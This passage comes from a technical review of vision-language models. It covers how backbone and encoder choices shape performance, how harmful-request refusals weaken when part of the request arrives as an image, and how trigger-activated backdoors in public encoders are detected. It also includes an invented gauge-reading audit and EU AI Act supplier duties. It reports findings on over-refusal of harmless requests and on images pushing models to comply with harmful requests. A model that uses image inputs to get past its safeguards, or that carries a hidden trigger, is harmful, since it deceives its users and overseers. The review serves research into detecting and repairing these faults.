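The last row shows that caption training alone did not produce the ability to answer questions, so that ability came from the language model's pretraining on text. Fine-tuning the language model on captions weakened the ability. Both versions in which the language model was trained worked better with a learning rate thirty times lower, so training every version identically would have put these two at a disadvantage.

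The ability to learn from examples also came from the language model, but little of that learning was specifically visual. Four examples raised the frozen version's score by 8.7 points and the blind version's by 7.1. Most of the gain must therefore have come from things that can be learned from the examples without a picture, such as how long an answer should be.

The evidence is clearer for factual knowledge. The captions used general words such as "person" instead of proper names, so any knowledge of named people or things had to come from text. With four examples, the system correctly answered 12.6 per cent of questions that require outside knowledge. The score fell to 6.6 per cent when a 400-million-parameter language model replaced the large one.

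### Two studies that disagree about the backbone

Merullo and colleagues trained only a connector between pretrained parts, and by 2024 researchers were running controlled comparisons of whole designs. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair et al., 2024) rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 and changed one choice at a time. Changing the vision encoder had a large effect, but using a stronger language model had no significant effect. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon et al., 2024) concluded instead that the language model's quality matters more than the encoder's.

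| | Karamcheti and colleagues | Laurençon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Llama 2 and Mistral | Llama 1 and Mistral |
| Effect of changing it | not significant | 62.5 to 67.6 |
| Encoders | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, ImageNet classifier | CLIP, EVA-CLIP, SigLIP |
| Effect of changing it | CLIP and SigLIP clearly better | 57.4 to 60.7 |
| Route into the backbone | visual tokens | cross-attention |
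| Tests | 12 benchmarks, four of them on locating objects | four benchmarks, with four worked examples |

Each study found the larger effect where its options differed more. Llama 1 scores 35.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad text exam, and Mistral scores 60.1 per cent. Llama 2 is newer than Llama 1, so replacing it with Mistral is a smaller change. Karamcheti and colleagues included two encoders trained without captions, while all three that Laurençon and colleagues compared were trained on images paired with text. Both studies therefore measured the difference between particular encoders, not how much the encoder matters in general.

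The tests also contribute to the contrast. Worked examples reward few-shot learning, which comes largely from the language model, while locating objects depends more on fine visual detail. Two details make the contrast less clear. The switch from CLIP to SigLIP also raised the image size from 224 to 384 pixels, so the change of encoder may not account for all of the 3.3-point gain. And the p-value for Mistral against Llama 2 was 0.031, which many researchers would call significant.

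The two studies also seem to disagree about whether to train the encoder. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti and colleagues found that training it along with the rest of the system made performance markedly worse, especially at locating objects. Laurençon and colleagues raised the score of their visual-token design from 60.3 to 69.5 by adding LoRA weights to the pretrained parts, and they suggest that LoRA explains the different outcome. It may, but the two experiments also had different baselines. Karamcheti and colleagues were already training the language model and only added training of the encoder. Laurençon and colleagues started with both parts frozen, so their whole gain could have come from training the language model.

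Later evidence on this point is still mixed, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a model that turns text and images into vectors for search. In that model, further training the Gemma 4 vision encoder greatly improved results on multimodal tasks.

### Swaps in a grid

A grid of combinations gives a fuller picture than single swaps. *Mordal* (2025) crossed four language models with four encoders. On questions about diagrams, the average score for each language model ran from 51.3 per cent (Mistral) to 63.1 per cent (Qwen), while the averages for the encoders all lay between 56.1 and 57.2 per cent. On photographs taken by blind people, the encoder mattered more, but by an amount that depended on its partner:

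| Backbone | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN | Gain from replacing DFN with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 41.2% | 44.8% | 34.4% | 10.4 |
| Mistral | 45.1% | 46.9% | 35.6% | 11.3 |
| Qwen | 43.3% | 44.6% | 38.9% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 37.9% | 38.1% | 35.2% | 2.9 |

A developer who tested the two encoders only with Llama 3 would think the choice hardly mattered. Mistral also beat Vicuna with each of these three encoders on the photographs but lost to it with all four on the diagrams, so which language model is better depends on the task.

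Brown and colleagues found a similar dependence in newer systems. When the backbone started from random weights, MetaCLIP, a public encoder, did as well as an encoder trained from random weights. When the backbone was already pretrained on text, MetaCLIP did worse than that encoder, mostly on charts, text in images and questions about visual detail. They suspect that MetaCLIP's features miss fine detail and that a backbone that already relies on text has to reshape them.

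An encoder's own test scores are also a poor guide to how well the full system will perform. In matched encoder swaps, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026, *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*) found that neither higher ImageNet accuracy nor greater encoder size reliably improved the full system. Fu and colleagues had similarly seen encoders change rank.

### Newer and smaller language models

Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, built systems on Llama 1, 2 and 3, each starting from the same CLIP encoder. Between the Llama 1 and Llama 3 systems, accuracy fell from 71.8 to 68.4 per cent on school science questions but rose from 61.8 to 65.6 per cent on questions about everyday scenes. On the scenes, the Llama 3 system tended to answer correctly questions that the older systems missed and to miss ones they got right, which the averages don't show.

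One reported ability appeared only with Llama 3. Asked for the latitude and longitude of a seismic event shown in an image, the systems with Llama 1 and 2 scored zero and the one with Llama 3 scored 76.5 per cent. But the older models had answered with a city and state, which the scoring could not use. The score falls linearly from 100 per cent for an exact answer to zero at an error of 5,000 kilometres, so 76.5 per cent corresponds to an average error of roughly 1,200 kilometres. Llama 3 may have contributed a tendency to answer in coordinates more than any skill at locating places.

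Retraining also weakens the comparison. The first training stage updated the encoder along with the connector and the language model, so the three finished systems no longer had the same encoder.

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, shrank the language model instead, from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion. Performance fell by 48 per cent at locating objects and by 38 per cent at judging which images look alike, but far less on science questions, although one might expect knowledge and reasoning to suffer most.

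Researchers tested whether the small models saw less or reasoned worse by splitting the task between two models. A multimodal model described the relevant details of the picture, and a separate language model answered from that description. Shrinking only the multimodal model's backbone lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on familiar tasks and 7 on a new benchmark, about as much as shrinking the model that answered. Some of this drop may come from poorer description rather than poorer perception, and instruction tuning had also trained every part, including the encoder. Still, the result suggests that perception does not depend on the encoder alone. Extra training on captions recovered some of the loss, so the small backbones had not reached their limit.

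### Visual ability learned from text

Swapping one pretrained language model for another changes the size, design and training data at once. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, avoided this by pretraining their own language models and varying only the text. Most had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. Each then received an encoder, a connector and the same instruction tuning.

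Increasing the share of text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, steadily improved the later answers about images until it reached about three-quarters of the mix. A small amount of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more made little difference. The researchers repeated the reasoning experiment with three encoders, MetaCLIP, DINOv2 and MAE (which learned by filling in hidden parts of images). All three systems improved in nearly the same way on tasks that need reasoning, but they followed no common pattern on tasks that mainly need perception.

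Han and colleagues also removed parts of the instruction data. Removing the perception examples did the most harm to reading text in images and answering general questions about them. Removing the reasoning examples had a modest effect. The researchers conclude that visual reasoning comes mostly from text, and that perception depends more on the encoder and the instruction tuning.

This is better evidence of origin than any swap of released models, because only the text differed. But the effects are small. In a search over mixtures, the average score ranged from 30.7 to 32.7 per cent, and every experiment used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much of the two-point difference is due to chance. Models that reason better may also guess better, and the paper notes that models can solve some visual tasks from language alone.

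The conclusion about perception is mostly consistent with the shrinking experiment, although the two seem to conflict. Han and colleagues also varied the size of their language models, and the ability to read text and charts depended much more on size than on the amount of pretraining text. Both studies therefore support the view that perception needs a large enough backbone, regardless of its pretraining text.

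### Refusals that weaken when images arrive

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, but a system built on such a model will sometimes comply when part of the request arrives as an image. One explanation is forgetting, in which fine-tuning for images damaged the language model's safeguard. The other is a shift, in which the safeguard is intact but image inputs move the internal vectors away from the region where the safeguard works.

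Some backbones have no safeguards for the whole system to inherit. Karamcheti and colleagues built systems on the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training. Their instruction data included 40,000 text conversations, some with refusals. Leaving out the conversations hardly changed the benchmark scores, but the resulting model gave openly racist answers. They describe this testing as cursory, but it suggests that the system's minimal safeguard came from a small part of the data used to assemble it.

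In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), Xu, Pang and colleagues ran the comparison that best separates forgetting from a shift. They collected 20,531 images of weapons, gore, pornography, alcohol and similar subjects, and used LLaVA-NeXT to caption each one. They asked each model to describe the objectionable content, giving it either the caption or the image. The table averages the refusal rates over their seven categories.

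| System | Original language model, caption | Full system, caption | Full system, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Forgetting is not the main cause, because it would have made the second column much lower than the first. The two are nearly equal, and the rates collapse only when the image is added. InstructBLIP provides the strongest evidence, because its developers kept the language model frozen, so it could not have forgotten anything. Failure to recognise the subjects does not explain LLaVA-1.6's result either, because that model, also called LLaVA-NeXT, wrote the captions. Refusing to describe a glass of beer protects nobody, so these rates are a better measure of how consistently a model refuses than of how safe it is.

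Xu, Pang and colleagues next looked for the layers where the probability of apology words rises fastest. Blocking attention to the harmful words reduced refusals of text more in those layers than in others. Adding the caption's average vector to the image's vectors in the same layers increased refusals of images. This is consistent with a shift, but the caption states the harmful content in words, so the safeguard may only have been responding to the caption.

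### Moving the vectors back

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, measured the shift directly. They subtracted the average vector for harmful written requests from the average for harmless ones to get a direction, s, from "harmful" to "harmless". They compared each request that included an image with a version that had a caption instead. The change caused by the image had a cosine similarity with s above 0.7 for harmful requests that got past the safeguard, and below 0.2 for those the model refused.

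Their repair, ShiftDC, removes the part of the change that lies along s:

x_new = x_image − [(x_image − x_caption) · s / ‖s‖²] s.

Taking the product of both sides with s gives x_new · s = x_caption · s. The repair therefore copies one coordinate from the caption run into the image run, which makes it a narrow form of activation patching. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as compliance:

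| Form of the harmful request | Complied | Complied after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.2% | |
| With an illustrative picture | 45.4% | 38.0% |
| With part of the request in the picture | 69.3% | 39.7% |

General performance hardly changed, with one benchmark score going from 30.5 to 30.4. The experiment is good evidence that this coordinate influences refusal and that the backbone still has a working safeguard. It doesn't explain why the image left the coordinate in the wrong place.

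Zou and colleagues attribute the shift to the mere presence of an image, partly because blank pictures also moved vectors towards "harmless". The compliance rates they measured support this less well. An illustrative picture slightly lowered compliance in three of the five models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5. The large increases came when the picture contained part of the request.

Other repairs also suggest that the backbone's safeguard is intact. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) also corrects the vectors while the model runs, and recovers much of the backbone's original behaviour. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions from harmful text that Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B refuse. Adding these directions to the models' vectors for risky combinations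 of image and text made refusal more likely, with less effect on harmless inputs. Directions extracted from text are less useful when the decision should depend on what the picture shows, so *Steering to Say No* (2026) trains its correction on the difference between pictures that call for refusal and pictures that don't.

Xu, Pang and colleagues instead changed the training, adding a penalty that pulls an image's vectors towards those of its caption in every layer. The share of images refused rose to an average of 21 per cent, while the underlying Mistral model refused 34 per cent of captions. Part of the increase depended on a related text that the system retrieves for each image.

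Forgetting could still be a cause in other systems. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that identify forgetting and harmful examples in the instruction data as causes, along with studies that found little loss on text. Fine-tuning a system on examples of refusal could help under either explanation, so its success would not reveal the cause. Anyone with the original language model can easily run the caption comparison.

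### A blank picture can also make a model stricter

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared identical requests with and without a blank image attached. Their main test used harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy and self-harm.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no image | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
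| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 37% |

The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals rose by 28 to 32 points over three runs. A blank image weakened the safeguard in two other open models, raising Pixtral-12B's compliance with harmful requests from 48 to 81 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's by 39 points. An image can therefore make a model more or less compliant, depending on how its developers trained it. Across three generations of one open model family, refusals rose by 8, 1 and 28 points, and only the last increase was significant.

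The wording of a prompt can produce the effect without an image. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14 per cent of the harmless requests with no system message (a standing instruction from the operator), 24 per cent with a message telling it to respond to the text, and 40 per cent when the message also mentioned an attached file, although there was none. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding filler text that took up as much space as the image did not raise refusals, so length alone was not the cause in that model.

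### Defects that come with a public encoder

Many systems reuse the same few public encoders, so a defect in one encoder can turn up in every system that uses it. Several of the blind spots in Qwen3-VL's encoder were already in the SigLIP2 encoder it came from. Systems can also inherit CLIP's tendency to label a picture according to a misleading word added to it, a defect that Shah and colleagues largely repaired by ablation.

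Some defects are planted deliberately. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an encoder that has one can pass every ordinary test. Many detection methods require the encoder's training data, which a developer who downloads it from a third party seldom has. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs only the suspect encoder and the input being checked. It examines each input as it arrives and flags those that seem to contain a trigger. This suits a system already in use, but it cannot certify in advance that an encoder has no backdoor.

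*Assimilation Matters* (2025) inspects the model for backdoors before use, without knowing the trigger. In backdoored text encoders, a trigger makes the vectors for all the words in an input unusually alike, so the method searches for inputs that produce this pattern. It also finds such inputs in clean models, which have backdoor-like features that nobody planted, so it needs a further filter to avoid false alarms. The method examines the text encoder of CLIP-type models, but LLaVA and similar systems use only the image encoder, so a clean result would not show that their encoder is free of backdoors.

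Both methods detect backdoors but do not remove them. If the encoder stayed frozen during assembly, its weights should exactly match the official release, so a mismatch would show that somebody had altered it. The engineer could then restore the official weights. The old connector would probably still work, because a backdoored encoder has to behave normally on ordinary images to escape notice. Comparing weights cannot find a backdoor that is already in the official release. It also fails for systems such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers trained the encoder further, because its weights should differ from the original anyway.

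## How would an auditor work through one kind of failure, and what access is needed?

An auditor can compare an encoder with its official release only if somebody says which release it came from. Many other tests need less information, and an invented case shows how much an auditor can learn from each. The task in the case is real, but all the numbers are made up.

A plant operator uses a vision-language model to check pressure gauges. The model receives a photograph and a written rule: close the valve above 6 bar, open it below 2 bar, and otherwise leave it alone. It names the wrong action for 200 of 1,000 photographs.

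Real models have done much worse. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025), the best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2 per cent of 1,272 real instrument photographs correctly. It gave the right unit 96.2 per cent of the time, so its errors were mainly in the value. Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Motion* that GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro still had limited ability on videos of moving gauges. Newer models have appeared since, and neither study shows which module was at fault.

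The FlagEval Team compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL whose encoders have the same number of parameters. The versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 14.6, 11.7 and 14.5 per cent, and the team infer that a larger language model doesn't improve fine perception. That may be right, but the same scores would result if all three language models were equally poor at using their encoders' output.

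### Write the correct reading into the question

The auditor first has a second person check the labels, because a needle between two marks allows more than one reading. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* accepts any value within an interval for this reason. The auditor does the same, and leaves out photographs whose interval includes 2 or 6 bar, because either of two actions would be defensible.

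The easiest informative test is to add the gauge reading to each failed question, in a sentence such as "The gauge reads 6.4 bar", and change nothing else. In the invented case, 140 of the 200 wrong answers become correct. The other 60 are provisionally classed as reasoning errors, since the model had the number and still misapplied the rule.

This test should come first because it takes only 200 more queries and needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor already has the correct readings, which were needed to score the answers. The test also leaves the auditor fewer errors to explain with more demanding tests.

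The auditor selected only wrong answers, so almost any change to the prompt will correct a few of them. As a control, the auditor adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length ("The gauge has a steel case"). This corrects 6 of the 200, so a handful of the 140 may be unstable answers rather than misread gauges. The auditor also repeats the 60 remaining questions without the photograph, in case the image was overriding the text, and the answers are still wrong.

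### Look for the reading inside the system

To examine the other 140 errors, the auditor trains one probe on the encoder's output and another on the connector's. The training photographs show 2,000 other gauges, so neither probe can succeed by memorising a dial. Each probe takes the patch vectors in order, not their average. The auditor counts a reading as recovered if the probe's prediction is within 0.2 bar of the true value.

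The probes recover the reading in 90 of the 140 errors at the encoder and in 85 after the connector.

| Provisional source | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: wrong even with the reading in the text | 60 | 30% |
| Reading not found at the encoder | 50 | 25% |
| Reading lost at the connector | 5 | 2.5% |
| Reading available to the backbone but unused | 85 | 42.5% |

With 200 errors, sampling alone leaves a margin of error of about 7 percentage points around the largest share. With 50, the margin would be about 14 points.

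The count of 5 connector errors is especially doubtful because it is the difference between two totals. Comparing the probes photograph by photograph, the auditor finds 8 readings that are recoverable only before the connector and 3 that are recoverable only after it. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 23 per cent of the time.

### Allow for probe errors and double faults

The probes can also get the reading right without using the needle. Most gauges in a plant sit near their normal pressure, so a probe that has learned that value will often be close. To measure how often this happens, the auditor digitally erases the needle from 200 photographs. The probes still "recover" the reading in 40 of them, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. On photographs that the system answered correctly, they find the reading 95 per cent of the time.

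The correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect tests then gives the number of errors in which the reading really reached the backbone:

(85 − 0.20 × 140) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 76.

The same calculation at the encoder gives 83, which leaves 57 readings missing there and 7 lost at the connector. These are estimated totals and don't identify which photographs the probes got wrong.

The 60 reasoning errors also need rechecking, because the system can fail in two ways on the same photograph. The connector probe recovers the reading in 39 of them, or 36 after the same correction. In the other 24, the model lacks the right number and would misapply the rule even if it had it.

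| Source | Provisional | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with the reading available | 60 for both rows | 36 |
| Reasoning, with the reading also missing | | 24 |
| Reading missing at the encoder | 50 | 57 |
| Reading lost at the connector | 5 | 7 |
| Reading available but unused | 85 | 76 |

The figure of 76 depends on the false-positive rate. It could be anywhere from 71 to 80 because of sampling error in the 200 erased photographs. The false-positive rate may also be higher on photographs where the encoder missed a visible needle. If it were 40 per cent, only 53 errors would belong in the last row.

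### Intervene, then repair

The auditor next increases the model's attention to the dial, as Veikherman and colleagues did with their target objects. This corrects 34 of the 85 errors with a recovered reading, but only 6 of the 55 without one. Increasing attention to a patch of wall by the same amount corrects 4 of the 85. So in many of the 85 cases, the backbone had usable evidence but gave it too little attention. The other 51 errors remain uncertain. Some are probably false positives, and others may need a different repair.

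The auditor then tests two repairs. One crops the photograph to the dial and enlarges it before it reaches the encoder, which avoids training a new connector. The other trains LoRA weights in the backbone to state gauge readings, with the encoder and connector frozen. To check the connector, the auditor also retrains it alone. The auditor runs every version, including the unmodified system, on the same 1,000 new photographs, because the old ones were already used to choose the repairs. For simplicity, this example assumes that the unmodified system again makes 200 errors.

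| Version | Wrong answers | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 200 | | |
| Enlarged dial | 165 | 60 | 25 |
| LoRA weights in the backbone | 130 | 90 | 20 |
| Enlarged dial and LoRA weights | 70 | 145 | 15 |
| Connector retrained | 195 | 14 | 9 |

Applied separately, the repairs remove 35 and 70 errors, but together they remove 130, 25 more than the sum. The extra 25 probably come from photographs in which the encoder missed the needle and the backbone would have neglected it anyway. After both repairs, 70 errors remain, close to the 60 reasoning errors that neither repair was meant to address.

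Enlarging the dial could also help the backbone, by spreading the needle over more visual tokens and removing distractions. The auditor can test whether it helped the encoder by retraining the encoder probe on enlarged pictures. If the probe now finds many of the missing readings, the crop helped the encoder.

### Test the difference on the same photographs

Since both versions answer the same photographs, only the answers that changed between right and wrong can show which version is better. McNemar's test uses just these. Let b be the number of errors corrected and c the number of new errors. If the repair made no real difference, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and

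χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. For the enlarged dial, χ² = (60 − 25)² / 85 = 14.4, which chance would produce about once in 7,000 trials. An auditor who treated the two results as separate samples, 200 errors against 165, would get a p-value of only 0.04.

For the retrained connector the counts are small, so an exact binomial calculation is safer. With 14 corrected and 9 new errors, the p-value is 0.40. The auditor cannot conclude from this that the connector is sound, because the test was too small to detect such an effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, the number of photographs needed is roughly

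n = 7.85 × d / g²,

where d is the share of answers that change and g is the net gain, also as a share. The enlarged dial, with d = 0.085 and g = 0.035, needs about 545 photographs. The retrained connector, with d = 0.023 and g = 0.005, needs about 7,200. The honest verdict on the connector is "undetermined, and small if present".

These calculations assume that the photographs are independent. If the 1,000 photographs show only 40 gauges, the uncertainty is larger than calculated, and the auditor should collect photographs of other gauges rather than more of the same ones.

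### What each test needs and how it can mislead

The table runs roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive.

| Test | What it needs | What a positive result supports | Most likely false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading written into the question | Interface, correct readings | Errors that disappear came from reading the gauge; those that remain came from later reasoning | The model trusts the picture over the text, or any new wording tips the answer |
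| Blank picture | Interface | If accuracy falls, the model was using the picture | A blank picture changes the model's behaviour in other ways |
| Enlarged dial | Interface | The system was losing fine detail | The crop helped the backbone, not the encoder |
| Probes before and after the connector | Weights, labelled photographs | The reading is recoverable at that point | The probe predicts the usual pressure |
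| More attention to the dial | Weights | The backbone had evidence it was neglecting | The change tips an unstable answer |
| Patching from a matched photograph | Weights, pairs that differ only in the needle | The patched vectors can determine the answer | The pair differs in something else |
| LoRA weights in the backbone | Weights, training photographs | The visual tokens already held enough evidence | The training taught the usual readings |
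| New encoder with a new connector | Weights, training data, more computing | The choice of encoder affects the fault | Retraining the connector produced the gain |
| Original module restored | Original weights | Later training introduced the fault | The restored module no longer suits its neighbours |
| Matched comparison | Original modules, training record, several training runs | The part that differs is the origin of the fault | The training runs differed by chance |

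Matched pairs of images are easier to generate with software than to photograph. The FlagEval Team's software draws 39 instrument designs with any chosen reading, so an auditor could use a similar program to make pairs that differ only in the needle's position. The auditor would still need to check on photographs any results from drawn gauges.

### Three levels of access

With only an interface to the finished system, the auditor could still separate the 60 reasoning errors from the other 140 and show that enlarging the dial helps. The auditor could also ask simpler questions, such as what the highest number on the dial is, or which two numbers the needle lies between. Where the interface allows it, turning written reasoning on and off is another easy check. When the FlagEval Team tried this with six models, reasoning made little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it, which suggests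 that the misreadings were not simply due to a lack of reasoning.

None of this would distinguish the 57 readings missing at the encoder from the 76 that the backbone did not use, because both failures produce the same wrong answer. The company may also crop pictures automatically or replace the model without notice, so the auditor should record the version and date of every run.

With open weights, an auditor can run the rest of the invented audit, including the probes, the attention test and the LoRA repair. From these, the auditor can learn where the reading stops being recoverable and which changes correct the answer, but usually not how the fault originated. If the finished encoder misses a needle, it may always have done so, or joint training may have damaged it.

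To settle that question, the auditor trains the same kind of probe on the encoder as first released and tests it on the same photographs. If that encoder misses the same needles, the defect predates assembly. If it finds them, the defect arose later, and saved copies from each training stage would show when. A training record adds information that the weights don't contain, such as whether any caption stated a gauge's reading.

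### What European law asks of suppliers

European Union law will govern some of this access. The AI Act places its main duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, broadly the firm that puts it on the market under its own name. A gauge reader that serves as a safety component in the supply of gas or water would count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, excludes components used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

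Article 25 covers firms that supply or change parts of such systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's consolidated text, requires a written agreement between the provider and any supplier of a model or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

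The exemption could leave a gap for systems assembled from public parts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. An encoder such as CLIP outputs only vectors, so it presumably would not qualify. A developer who combined a free encoder with a free language model would need an agreement with the language model's supplier but could demand nothing from the encoder's supplier, even if the encoder caused the failure.

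A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments added the list of what the original provider must supply and introduced fines for breaching these duties or the supplier rule.

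As of December 2026, Article 25 is due to take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union has also moved machinery to its own sectoral rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to those rules, but the requirements need not reflect Article 25. An auditor of a gauge reader built into a machine may therefore have less to rely on than one auditing the same model in a waterworks.

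### When a changed model counts as a new one

Separate duties already apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a firm that modifies somebody else's model as a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

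Attaching an encoder will rarely take enough compute to come close to the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fully training a 7-billion-parameter backbone on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/800 of the lower substitute threshold. A firm can therefore change how a model handles images, and weaken its refusals in the process, without becoming a provider of a general-purpose model. Firms that pass the threshold have to document only their modification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

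The original model's provider must give documentation to firms that build on the model, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the types of input and output, and the provenance of the training data. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and is enforceable by fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The FAQ's list does not include the origin of individual modules or which of them stayed frozen, and an auditor needs both to establish where a fault came from.

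*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers the case where a supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system with a newer version. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, anticipated the change. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications and on duties along the supply chain.

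Schnurr also describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds afterwards. If the supplier makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, the alarms may become less reliable, even though the alarm system is unchanged and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The driving system that Wu and colleagues studied got worse in the same way. A legal test applied to one component at a time can miss this kind of failure, so an auditor should rerun the whole system's tests after any component changes.

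Such audits would take much less work if developers kept a short record for each module, listing the exact release they started from, a digital fingerprint of its weights, and the training stages that changed them. If developers also saved the weights at the end of each stage, an auditor could find which stage introduced a fault without repeating the training.
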